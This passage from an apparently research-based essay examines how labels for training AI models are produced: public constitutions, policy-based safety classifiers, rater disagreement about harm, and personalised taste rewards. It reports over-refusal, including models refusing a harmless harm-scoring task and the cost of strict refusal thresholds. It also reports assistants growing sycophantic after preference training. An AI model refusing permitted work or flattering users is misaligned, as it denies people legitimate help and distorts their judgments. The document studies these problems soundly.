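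Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 98% of A and 62% of B agree with has 86% support overall but scores only 0.61. A statement that 80% of A and 92% of B agree with has 84% support overall and scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would pass, although the first has more support overall.

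A large opinion group can block a rule that most people like, so Caputo is only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule. The description fits better when the minority is scattered across both groups, because it then can't block the rule. If 10% of each group opposed a rule and everyone else agreed, the rule would score 0.81 and pass easily.

The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and not on the basis of how much agreement a rule ought to have. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The method also favours uncontroversial rules, because divisive statements tend to fall below the cut-off. The researchers didn't ask participants how to resolve conflicts between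 the rules that passed.

OpenAI had to infer general rules from rankings of responses. In one method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements between participants and the Spec, proposed new wording, and kept proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a person can't read everything if the survey grows much larger.

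The automated method also depends on how the model interprets the Spec. A proposed change might help only because that model had misread the old text, and a different model could lead to other changes.

Hitzig and colleagues kept the conflicts in one version of CoVal and removed them from another. CoVal-full contains an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. CoVal-core usually keeps four that have high average ratings and don't conflict with each other. The researchers acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

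In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at +6 contributes 12 points. Participants didn't see the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion has only one rating, from its author. If that rating is +10, the criterion contributes 10 points, nearly as much as the one that 16 people supported. The full version therefore gives individual opinions a lot of weight, while the core version mostly drops those that conflict with more popular ones.

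Removing conflicts doesn't make the core criteria neutral. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under one core criterion, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions, and under another, it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The two arguably conflict, and a parent with traditional religious beliefs might not think that affirmation helps explain those beliefs.

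### What the public's views changed

About half of the concepts in Huang and colleagues' public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models performed almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability.

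It is unclear which model was less harmful. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, but the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point gap on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model declined political opinion questions more often, and its answers were 2–3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. A constitution drawn from the public can therefore make a model's answers less representative of public opinion, in this case probably because people asked for impartiality.

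These differences suggest that the constitution had an effect, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow each principle in their constitutions.

OpenAI's survey led to narrower changes. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI consultancy's summary of the project, the Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new wording mostly clarifies this rule by specifying that the content must be for a broad or unspecified audience and that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician or party.

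CoVal offers a way to measure models, and Hitzig and colleagues tested whether its scores matched people's choices. They showed 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. People preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the combined ranking. Chance would give 50% on both measures. The core and full versions did about equally well, so on these responses the minority criteria did little to help predict what most people would choose. A developer who wants a record of what the minority thinks would still have a reason to keep them.

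### Who kept the final say

Huang and colleagues invited the public to write the rules but controlled each step from the opening examples to the final wording. They based seven of the 21 statements that started the vote on principles in Anthropic's constitution. They disclose these choices, so readers are less likely to attribute them to the public. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained its commercial Claude models on its own constitution.

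In OpenAI's project, internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. The company says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect higher-level rules. OwnYourAI lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt despite considerable support. OpenAI rejected political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass targeting, and postponed allowing erotica for adults until it had better safeguards.

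OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Participants judged single responses, and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if campaigns sent millions of tailored messages, or if children got access to erotica. But a company that can overrule the public, even for good reasons, is using public opinion as evidence, in Coyne's sense, rather than giving participants authority. The same is true of CoVal. Hitzig and colleagues describe its scores as a diagnostic and say that a higher score isn't always better, because participants' criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

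OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's limitations, since people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. It also didn't check the final proposals with participants, though doing so seems feasible. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman worked with 500 Americans to build a "moral graph" of which values participants considered wiser than others. Of the participants, 89% thought the result was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. To give such a panel real authority, a developer would have to say before the vote which decisions it will accept as binding.

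## Should safety labels follow a written policy?

Developers are least likely to accept a public panel's judgments as binding when a wrong answer could get someone hurt. Safety labelling therefore tends to be prescriptive, with exceptions such as Anthropic's early red-teaming data.

One reason to label from a written policy is consistency. If an assistant answers a question about drug interactions on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, users can't tell what the rule is, and someone with bad intentions can keep asking until it answers. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on a family of safety classifiers, describes a written policy as a common framework that makes raters more consistent and less subjective. It treats this as a precondition for training an effective classifier.

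A written policy also lets a company defend a refusal by pointing to a clause, which the user can then challenge.

Rare but severe harms are another reason to follow a written policy. Suppose one in 100,000 requests of a certain kind comes from someone who will use the answer to do harm, and that harm is a million times as bad as a needless refusal. Answering then does, on average, as much harm as ten needless refusals, so the assistant should refuse all such requests. A rater who sees only one of them will probably think it looks ordinary and vote to answer it, while a policy writer can consider all 100,000 together. But nobody knows the real numbers, and a policy writer who overestimates the danger will make the assistant refuse too often.

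### How a classifier applies a policy

Many safety classifiers learn their categories from labelled examples, so a developer who changes the policy has to relabel the data and retrain the classifier. Some newer ones read the policy as part of their input. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard is one of these, and *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety systems to new policies without retraining, describes how to run it:

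1. The operator writes or chooses a policy. *CourtGuard* used detailed safety policies from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.
2. The operator puts the policy in the part of the input reserved for the developer's instructions, and sets how much reasoning the model should do.
3. The operator puts the prompt and response in a separate part of the input, as material to judge.
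4. The model writes out its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another.

Software can then use the verdict to block the response or store it as a safety label. Suppose the policy allows general explanations of how a poison affects the body but prohibits instructions for using it. A student's question about how the poison affects the heart would pass. If the operator deletes the exception for general explanations, the same exchange should then fail without retraining.

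Rule-based rewards build a policy into the assistant's training. A model checks whether each of several short statements is true of a response, and software converts the results into points. For example, a developer might give a response 1 point for suggesting a safer alternative, −1 for lecturing the user and −5 for including prohibited detail. If these points are added to an ordinary reward model's score, a response with prohibited detail has to be more than 6 points better in other ways to outscore one that suggests a safer alternative. The developer, not the raters, decides how serious a violation is.

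The policy still needs interpretation, and models can read it differently, as Zhang and colleagues found with OpenAI's Model Spec.

A classifier's written reasoning doesn't prove that its verdict is right. *GSPR* (2025), a project to train safety models that reason about policies, includes a prompt that gives a model the correct label and asks the model to explain it. This makes worked examples easy to produce, but a model can probably defend a wrong label just as fluently. Reviewers should check the content against the policy clause rather than rely on the explanation.

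A policy also has to define what counts as the same request. A novelist and an anonymous user might ask for the same facts. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) sorts the safety rules that models state for themselves into three types, plus "opaque" for rules too vague to classify. Under an absolute rule, the model refuses both users. A conditional rule allows specific exceptions, perhaps for fiction. Under a framing-sensitive rule, the answer changes with the phrasing, so the anonymous user might succeed by claiming to be a novelist. The absolute rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but it requires the model to refuse real novelists too.

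### How much people differ about harm

Several datasets show how much people's views of harm vary. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. PluriHarms, from Li and colleagues, contains harm scores for prompts alone. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied responses that a model without safety training gave to gender-related prompts.

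| Dataset | Raters | Items | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 in the US, 104 after quality checks | 350 conversations, all rated by everyone | Yes, no or unsure on 16 safety questions |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India | 990 conversations, 60–70 ratings each | Yes, no or unsure on 24 safety questions |
| PluriHarms | 100 in the US | 150 prompts, all rated by everyone | 0–100 for harm |
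| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 in the US and Germany | 1,761 prompt–response pairs, about three ratings each | Five 5-point scales, including toxicity |

DICES isn't purely descriptive. Raters answered specific questions, such as whether a conversation incited hatred, and a single "yes" was enough for that rater's rating of the whole conversation to count as unsafe. As with any strict checklist, each question adds another chance for a mistaken "yes" to make the rating unsafe. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found more violations when they computed them from separate features. About a third of all DICES-350 ratings were unsafe, and some of these may be due to such mistakes.

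*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a large difference between racial groups. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

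The researchers chose that conversation as an illustration, so the 34-point gap isn't typical. Across both parts of DICES, race alone had no clear effect for most groups once the researchers controlled for other factors. Combinations of race and gender mattered more, with South Asian women more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe and East Asian women less likely. The paper is inconsistent about age, but its tables and conclusion indicate that younger raters were stricter.

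Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether people in the same group agree with each other more than with everyone else. Their index is:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

A value of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. In DICES-350, White men scored 1.26 (0.218 / 0.173), partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women scored 0.54 (0.073 / 0.134), so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Most groups were close to 1. Agreement was low both within racial groups (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15–0.22) and across them (0.16–0.19 on the cross-group equivalent).

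Much of the variation lies between individuals. Homan and colleagues' estimates imply that about 32% of the variation in ratings came from differences between conversations, and 28% from some raters being stricter than others. The remaining 40% includes both raters' reactions to particular conversations and plain inconsistency. Accounting for demographic factors and their combinations barely reduced the differences between raters. The paper also attributes nearly 30% of the variation to its predictors, which is hard to reconcile with such a small reduction, although those predictors also include the phase of data collection.

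In PluriHarms, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in harm scores. Raters' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones.

The differences between individuals aren't all noise. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts, its average error in predicting that person's other scores was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 when they showed it everyone's average scores instead. People seem to have somewhat stable standards of harm that their demographics don't reveal, even if Ghafouri and colleagues are right that some raters are inconsistent.

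In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% probably refers to odds rather than to the rating scale, because their statistical model works in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving one of the higher toxicity ratings, an 18% cut in the odds would give a man a 45% chance. Toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly by politics, ethnicity or age, though Black and conservative raters found the responses more emotionally aware.

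Raters disagreed about 85% of the pairs, but that figure counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a disagreement. Agreement on toxicity within each group was moderate at best, with Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33–0.44.

These differences carried over to models trained on the ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. The larger reduction may be partly due to the amount of data, because there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 pairs on which to take a majority vote.

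### Do people agree about the extremes?

A safety policy would be easier to write if people disagreed only about requests that fall between the clearly harmless and the clearly terrible. The policy could then set the labels for the extremes and leave the rest to public debate.

PluriHarms seems to support this, since disagreement was highest for prompts written at harm levels of 0.4–0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But only about nine of its 150 prompts lie outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8, because the design allotted 1% of prompts to each end of the scale and 2% to each adjacent level.

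Part of the pattern is also mathematical. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for scores with an average of m is:

√(m × (100 − m))

On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is 50 when the average is 50, but only 30 when the average is 90. Scores near the end of the scale have less room to spread out, so prompts with extreme averages will tend to show more agreement regardless of what people think.

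DICES offers a better test because experts separately judged the severity of many conversations. Homan and colleagues estimated that an Indigenous rater had a 20% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe and a 53% chance of calling an extreme one unsafe. For White raters, those two probabilities differed by only 11 percentage points. The two groups therefore differed more on the conversations that experts considered worst, and neither was close to unanimous. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

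Google's in-house experts, who write rater guidelines as part of their job, also disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the individual conversations in DICES-350. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The raters were more lenient despite the rule that a single "yes" made a conversation unsafe, which should have made them stricter.

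People may well agree that a model shouldn't help someone commit murder, as Kirk and colleagues expect, but a developer can't assume that ordinary raters will recognise everything a specialist considers extreme.

### One conversation, two kinds of label

Suppose a developer's policy prohibits responses that "encourage or make light of violence against a protected group", and raters apply it to the lynching conversation. Some might think the cheerful reply makes light of lynching, while others might think the chatbot simply didn't understand the phrase. The policy's owner settles the disagreement by adding the conversation to the guidelines as an example of a violation. From then on, careful raters should all label it unsafe.

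That label gives the developer a reason to train the assistant to avoid such replies. It doesn't record that a third of the DICES raters saw nothing unsafe, or that Black raters were much more likely to object.

A descriptive label preserves the split of 59% unsafe, 34% safe and 8% unsure. If the developer also records who gave each rating, the data show how groups differ. But the developer can't tell from the ratings whether raters saw incitement, an insult or just a clueless chatbot, or what to do about the reply. A majority verdict would also depend on the mix of raters. At the rates for White and Black raters, 43% of ratings would be "unsafe" in a pool that was 80% White and 20% Black, compared with 53% in an evenly split pool.

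Part of the trouble is that "unsafe" can answer at least three different questions:

| Case | Does it break the policy? | Would it harm someone? | Would people object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply about the lynching tree | Yes, under the example added above | It gives no practical help with violence, but could distress the user | Many would, especially Black raters |
| A question about what research papers record on methods of self-harm | Depends on whether the policy exempts research | Depends heavily on who is asking | PluriHarms raters were divided |
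| A dull technical question that supplies the missing step in a dangerous project | Yes, if specialists foresaw it | Possibly many people | Probably few, because it looks harmless |
| **Who can answer** | Raters trained on the policy | Specialists and people at risk | A survey of the community |

The middle question is the hardest to answer from the text alone. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) splits it into two seven-point scales, one for how likely a response is to harm a particular user and one for how severe the harm would be. Advising someone with no income to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood score, though the same advice might suit a profitable business. Similarly, a nurse trying to make a hospital ward safer and a patient on that ward could ask the assistant the same question about self-harm, and a rater who doesn't know which of them is asking can only guess how harmful a response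 would be.

### Should the community decide what is offensive?

Coyne would answer the last question in the table by consulting community standards. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive for an assistant to repeat offensive words from popular songs. No laboratory test could settle that, and a developer's staff have no special insight into it, so the natural approach is to ask people what they think.

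Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, already uses the kind of percentage label that Coyne favours. As Bhandari explains, if three out of ten raters find a comment toxic, its label is 0.3. The developer still has to decide whether 30% is enough to block a comment. A survey can't determine that, because someone who is mildly annoyed and someone who is deeply hurt each count as one objection.

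The developer also has to decide which community to ask. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed a second dataset in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of social media posts. Agreement was only 0.09–0.14 within regions such as Western Europe or Latin America, and 0.09–0.11 across them. People in a region may tend towards certain judgments, but most of them don't apply a common standard.

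A majority may also overlook abuse aimed at a minority. Bhandari describes a study of cyberbullying in which outside raters were less likely than the posts' authors to notice implicit bullying. Coyne offers a partial answer by arguing that people in the right position can sometimes foresee harms that outsiders would miss. A developer looking for such harms should therefore recruit a diverse group, even if its proportions don't match the population's. That seems right, but the developer is then asking about harm instead of public opinion, and should collect separate labels for the two.

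Surveys are a much worse guide to specialist dangers such as biological or cyber misuse. Most people can't tell whether a technical detail is standard textbook material or removes the last obstacle to an attack. Li and colleagues found that harm scores rose most with direct, tangible dangers such as crime and harm to children. A dry question about laboratory technique or network settings may contain none of these cues, so the public could tolerate it just because it doesn't sound dangerous.

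This is a strong objection to deciding all safety labels by opinion poll, but Coyne doesn't recommend that and would have relevant experts judge factual dangers. For offensiveness, Coyne's advice is reasonably sound, as long as the developer reports each group's results separately and admits that it chose the cut-off. The developer can then write the result into its policy, for example by allowing song lyrics on request but not slurs aimed at the user, and have raters apply that rule consistently.

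### The cost of a strict standard

A strict policy makes an assistant refuse more harmless requests. Such over-refusal often happens because a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, resembles a dangerous one. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes XSTest, a test set for this "exaggerated safety". It also describes an extension of XSTest that includes responses, which researchers can use to test safety classifiers as well as assistants.

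Over-refusal is hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and compare two standards:

| | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 2% | 5% |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,998 | 4,995 |

Even under the looser standard, about 95% of refusals are mistakes. Switching to the stricter standard would block four more dangerous requests and 2,997 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous request is at least 750 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is easy to believe for requests for help with a biological weapon but not for requests for a rude joke, so a developer should set the cut-off separately for each kind of harm.

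Li and colleagues asked models from 2025 to score how harmful the PluriHarms prompts were, which doesn't require helping with any of them. Claude Opus 4 still refused 14.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%, while GPT-5 and several other Claude models never refused. These rates aren't estimates of how often users meet a needless refusal, because most of the prompts were deliberately borderline. Refusals also need to be counted separately from other failures, because one small Qwen model refused nothing but completed only 66% of the task.

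Labeling prompts alone can add to the problem. Li and colleagues had people rate prompts without responses, partly because safety filters usually examine prompts. But a prompt's label can't show whether an answer explains a danger or makes it worse. If a developer blocks every prompt that raters find alarming, someone who asks about self-harm may get a refusal instead of a supportive reply. Google's ShieldGemma policy covers outputs separately, with the user's message serving only as context, so it can allow a safe answer to an alarming question.

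Yes-or-no labels also make a strict standard harder to relax. Li and colleagues compared verdicts from WildGuard, a classifier trained to call prompts safe or unsafe, with people's harm scores on a scale from 0 to 1. WildGuard's average error was 0.403, slightly worse than the 0.386 for random guesses. It can still be useful, because any yes-or-no verdict is off by 0.5 when people score a prompt in the middle of the scale. Its error fell to 0.364 when the researchers used its estimated probabilities instead. A developer who stores only the verdicts can't tell which prompts barely crossed the threshold for unsafe, and may have to relabel everything to change that threshold.

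The choice of raters matters too. On the DICES-350 conversations, replacing the majority's verdicts with the experts' would raise the share labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points. Either the experts would have an assistant withhold many acceptable replies, or the majority would let through many harmful ones. To find out which, a developer could ask specialists what harm each disputed reply might do and ask users whether they would object to it. If the specialists find no realistic danger and hardly any users object, the policy is probably too strict.

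## Should labels about taste follow any standard?

Taste labels, which are judgments of style, tone, humour or literary quality, differ from safety labels in two ways. Specialists can say whether a disputed reply about a poison is dangerous, but no specialist can settle whether a retirement toast should be dry or sentimental. A dangerous answer can also hurt people who never saw it, so a developer needs one rule for everybody, whereas a toast mostly matters to the person who asked for it. An assistant can serve two users well by writing a dry toast for one and a sentimental toast for the other.

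Pooling the labels throws this advantage away. Suppose half of a developer's raters like dry humour, half like sentiment, and they score three toasts out of 10:

| Toast | Dry half | Sentimental half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Sentimental | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Bland | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A reward model trained on the averages ranks the bland toast first, though it is nobody's favourite. Giving each half its favourite would raise the average score from 6 to 9.

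Pairwise votes don't solve the problem. If raters always vote for the toast they score higher, every comparison splits evenly and the reward model scores all three toasts the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same outcome for two users who disagree about formal and casual responses. Any slight habit that raters share, such as choosing the longer response, then breaks the tie.

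### How far readers agree

For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each read 100 pairs of 150-word extracts and choose one from each pair. The extracts came from old novels, modern fiction, poetry and online stories, and AI models wrote some of them. Readers agreed with one another very little. But a model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices correctly 75.8% of the time, and training on only 15 choices gave an accuracy of around 70%. Much of the disagreement therefore can't have come from carelessness.

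A model trained to predict the majority's choice reached 67.7% accuracy, about the same as a general-purpose model that had seen none of the readers' data. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of personal models. Sixty people each made 100 choices over 2,000 pairs, or about three votes per pair, so the majority was often two readers against one. With a bigger panel, the majority might have been steadier and easier to predict.

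Agreement about which joke is funnier depends on how far apart the jokes rank. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts picked the funnier of two captions for a cartoon, without being given a definition of "funny". Any two of them agreed 77% of the time when one caption ranked 10th and the other 1,000th, and 68% of the time when the captions ranked 30th and 300th.

In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes based on headlines, with an agreement rate of 31.7%. That probably means all three agreed on 19 pairs, while random choices would have produced about 15. A model acting as judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) found that models' scores for *oogiri*, a Japanese game of comic replies, correlated only weakly with people's. Models and people disagreed about replies unrelated to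 the prompt, which people consistently found unfunny. The paper suggests that training had made the models reluctant to give low scores.

People's tastes in style seem fairly stable. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from the PRISM dataset and found that participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded certain features, especially length. Longer responses generally scored higher, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less.

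Asking people about their general priorities was less informative. Those who said they valued a quality such as creativity tended to favour models that other participants found creative, but their answers didn't predict how much they would reward length. Chung and colleagues found that readers' descriptions of their own tastes had limited use too. A developer who wants to know someone's taste would therefore learn more by asking "Would you like this shorter?" than "How much do you value concision?"

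### Experts and general readers

A developer who wants a single standard of good prose still has to decide whose judgment it should follow. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same, either from a prompt alone or after further training on an author's complete works. 28 of the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing which ones humans had written.

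| Judgment | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Experts' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | about 27% | about 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, AI trained on the author | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style match, prompted AI | about 29% | about 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style match, AI trained on the author | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The paper reports a six- to eight-fold preference among experts for human writing over prompted AI writing. But its published probabilities for the trained models show that its odds ratios are the squares of ordinary odds, so the real preference was nearer 2.5 to 1. The table's percentages for prompted AI account for this.

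A developer using the general readers' labels would have rewarded the prompted AI's prose, while one using the experts' labels would have penalised it. The experts' higher agreement makes their labels easier to learn from, but it doesn't prove they saw quality more clearly. They had similar training and wrote the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. The general readers' low kappa could again reflect varied tastes or weak preferences.

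*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies that also found this split. Ordinary readers preferred AI text, even to Shakespeare, while writing students rated AI and human text about equally and experts preferred professional writers. The paper grouped readers by the textual features they rewarded, and the groups closely matched expertise. One group, mostly lay readers, prioritized accessible, linguistically rich text.

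*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a model's scores for novelty predicted both expert and crowd preferences, but its scores for pragmaticality, roughly whether an expression makes sense in context, predicted only the crowd's. The two groups judged different texts, which may have affected this comparison of readers.

### How much of taste fits in a rubric?

Experts can apply their taste only to the texts they read themselves, so a developer who wants other raters to apply it needs written criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's shared taste such criteria can capture. They collected 317 million existing judgments of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on stories and magazine editors' picks, rather than hiring raters. They had AI models propose criteria and then scored the texts against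 them. One predictor used only these scores, while another also used the texts themselves.

They compared the predictors by AUC, the chance of ranking a successful text above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5:

share captured by criteria = (AUC from criteria − 0.5) / (AUC from criteria and text − 0.5)

For upvotes on a Reddit story forum, the AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the criteria captured 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. Some of the remainder may have little to do with quality. The researchers estimate that removing features unrelated to quality would lower the second AUC towards 0.73, which would raise the criteria's share to just over 70%.

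Criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on jokes. For expert best-of lists in creative writing, reading the text added nothing beyond the criteria. This suggests that editors' taste is easier to turn into guidelines than a crowd's. However, expert picks were often hard to predict by either method, so the criteria may miss much of what editors respond to. People may also find some criteria hard to use, such as "virality", which was one of the strongest for jokes but which a human rater would have to guess. The study also treats purely personal preference as noise, so capturing a high share of the predictable preference doesn't mean that everyone would like the same joke.

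*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives an example of prescriptive taste labels. Eleven experts trained for eight hours, then scored creative writing in English and Chinese from 0 to 3. A 3 was for original, publishable work, and a 2 was for competent but predictable writing. A rater who loves predictable detective stories would have to set that preference aside. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs of texts for which at least two of three raters agreed on the better text.

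Four ordinary reward models picked the experts' choice only 52.7% of the time. The paper reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but only one of the three reached that figure, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored 50–63% across the two languages. Two of the ordinary models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which is probably a copying error. The researchers tested existing models without training them on the rubric, so the low scores show that ordinary preference training doesn't teach these standards. A reward model trained on the rubric might still learn them.

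### Scoring a response for one person

A developer can also keep taste labels descriptive and stop pooling them. A user-conditioned reward model's score, r(x, y, u), depends on information about the user, *u*, as well as the prompt *x* and the response *y*, while an ordinary reward model uses only *x* and *y*.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes several ways to represent the user. The model can learn what to associate with a user's ID, infer a summary from the user's past choices, or use some of those choices as examples. A developer can also train a separate model for each person.

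The reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) needs to learn much less about each user. It uses everyone's labels to learn a shared set of features, then learns a short list of weights for each person:

score for one user = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose the features are dryness and warmth. The dry toast has a dryness of 3 and a warmth of 0, and the sentimental toast has a dryness of 0 and a warmth of 3. A user whose weights are 0.5 for dryness and −0.2 for warmth gives the toasts scores of 1.5 and −0.6, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this user will choose the dry toast 89% of the time. Swapping the weights reverses the prediction without changing the shared features. A real model learns its features in training, and they may not correspond to anything as easy to name as dryness.

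Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports large gains from a few answers per user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) personalised the assistant itself instead of a separate reward model and found much smaller gains.

| Source | How it represents the user | Data per person | Gain over a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
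| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | Personal weights on shared components | Fewer than 10 answers | AUC 10–15% higher |
| Chung and colleagues | A separate model | 90 choices | 75.8% accuracy, against 67.7% for predicting the majority's choice |
| Chen and colleagues | Several kinds, including personal weights on text features | A median of 6 conversations | At most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy |
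| Kirk and colleagues | Ten learned tokens, placed before the prompt | The person's earlier PRISM ratings | Marginal |

The first and third results are hard to reconcile, because both come at least partly from PRISM. The baselines may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues' shared model already used many features of each response, including which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen, so adding personal information could help less. Improving the shared model raised accuracy by 1.11 points, over eight times the largest gain from personal information.

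Kirk and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a generic model, one had a description of the user in its prompt, one was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one was also trained on the user's own. Participants preferred the two trained on ratings, but the one with the extra training on their own ratings did only slightly better than the other. Some participants' tastes may have changed in two years. The conversations covered values, controversies, emotional wellbeing and topics the participants chose, so the result may not apply to fiction or jokes, where tastes could differ more.

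### Sparse data, flattery and agreement

Most users will never label 90 pairs of responses. Training a separate model for each person performed poorly in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, because it couldn't learn from what users have in common. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's small number of labels by having that user's model label extra responses, keeping only the labels the model is confident about. But if the model is wrong about someone's taste, training on its own confident labels could reinforce the error.

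More data wouldn't remove the risk of flattery, because a reward model that accurately predicts the choices of someone who enjoys praise will score praise highly. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made assistants more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in the short term, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects.

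Personalisation could also reinforce a user's opinions. Someone who always picks the response that shares their view on immigration produces the same kind of label as someone who always picks the toast with dry humour. A developer could let personal weights affect only length, formality and humour, and score accuracy by the same standard for everyone. This requires people to be able to identify what each feature represents, which may not be possible when the model learns its own features.

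Users might also object to how a developer learns their tastes. Participants in PRISM-X viewed being asked for their preferences more favourably than having them inferred from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

### Style in public voting

Public chatbot voting shows on a large scale what people reward without a standard. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, recalculated its rankings to control for response length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The rankings changed, and the announcement, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024), concluded that style had a strong effect.

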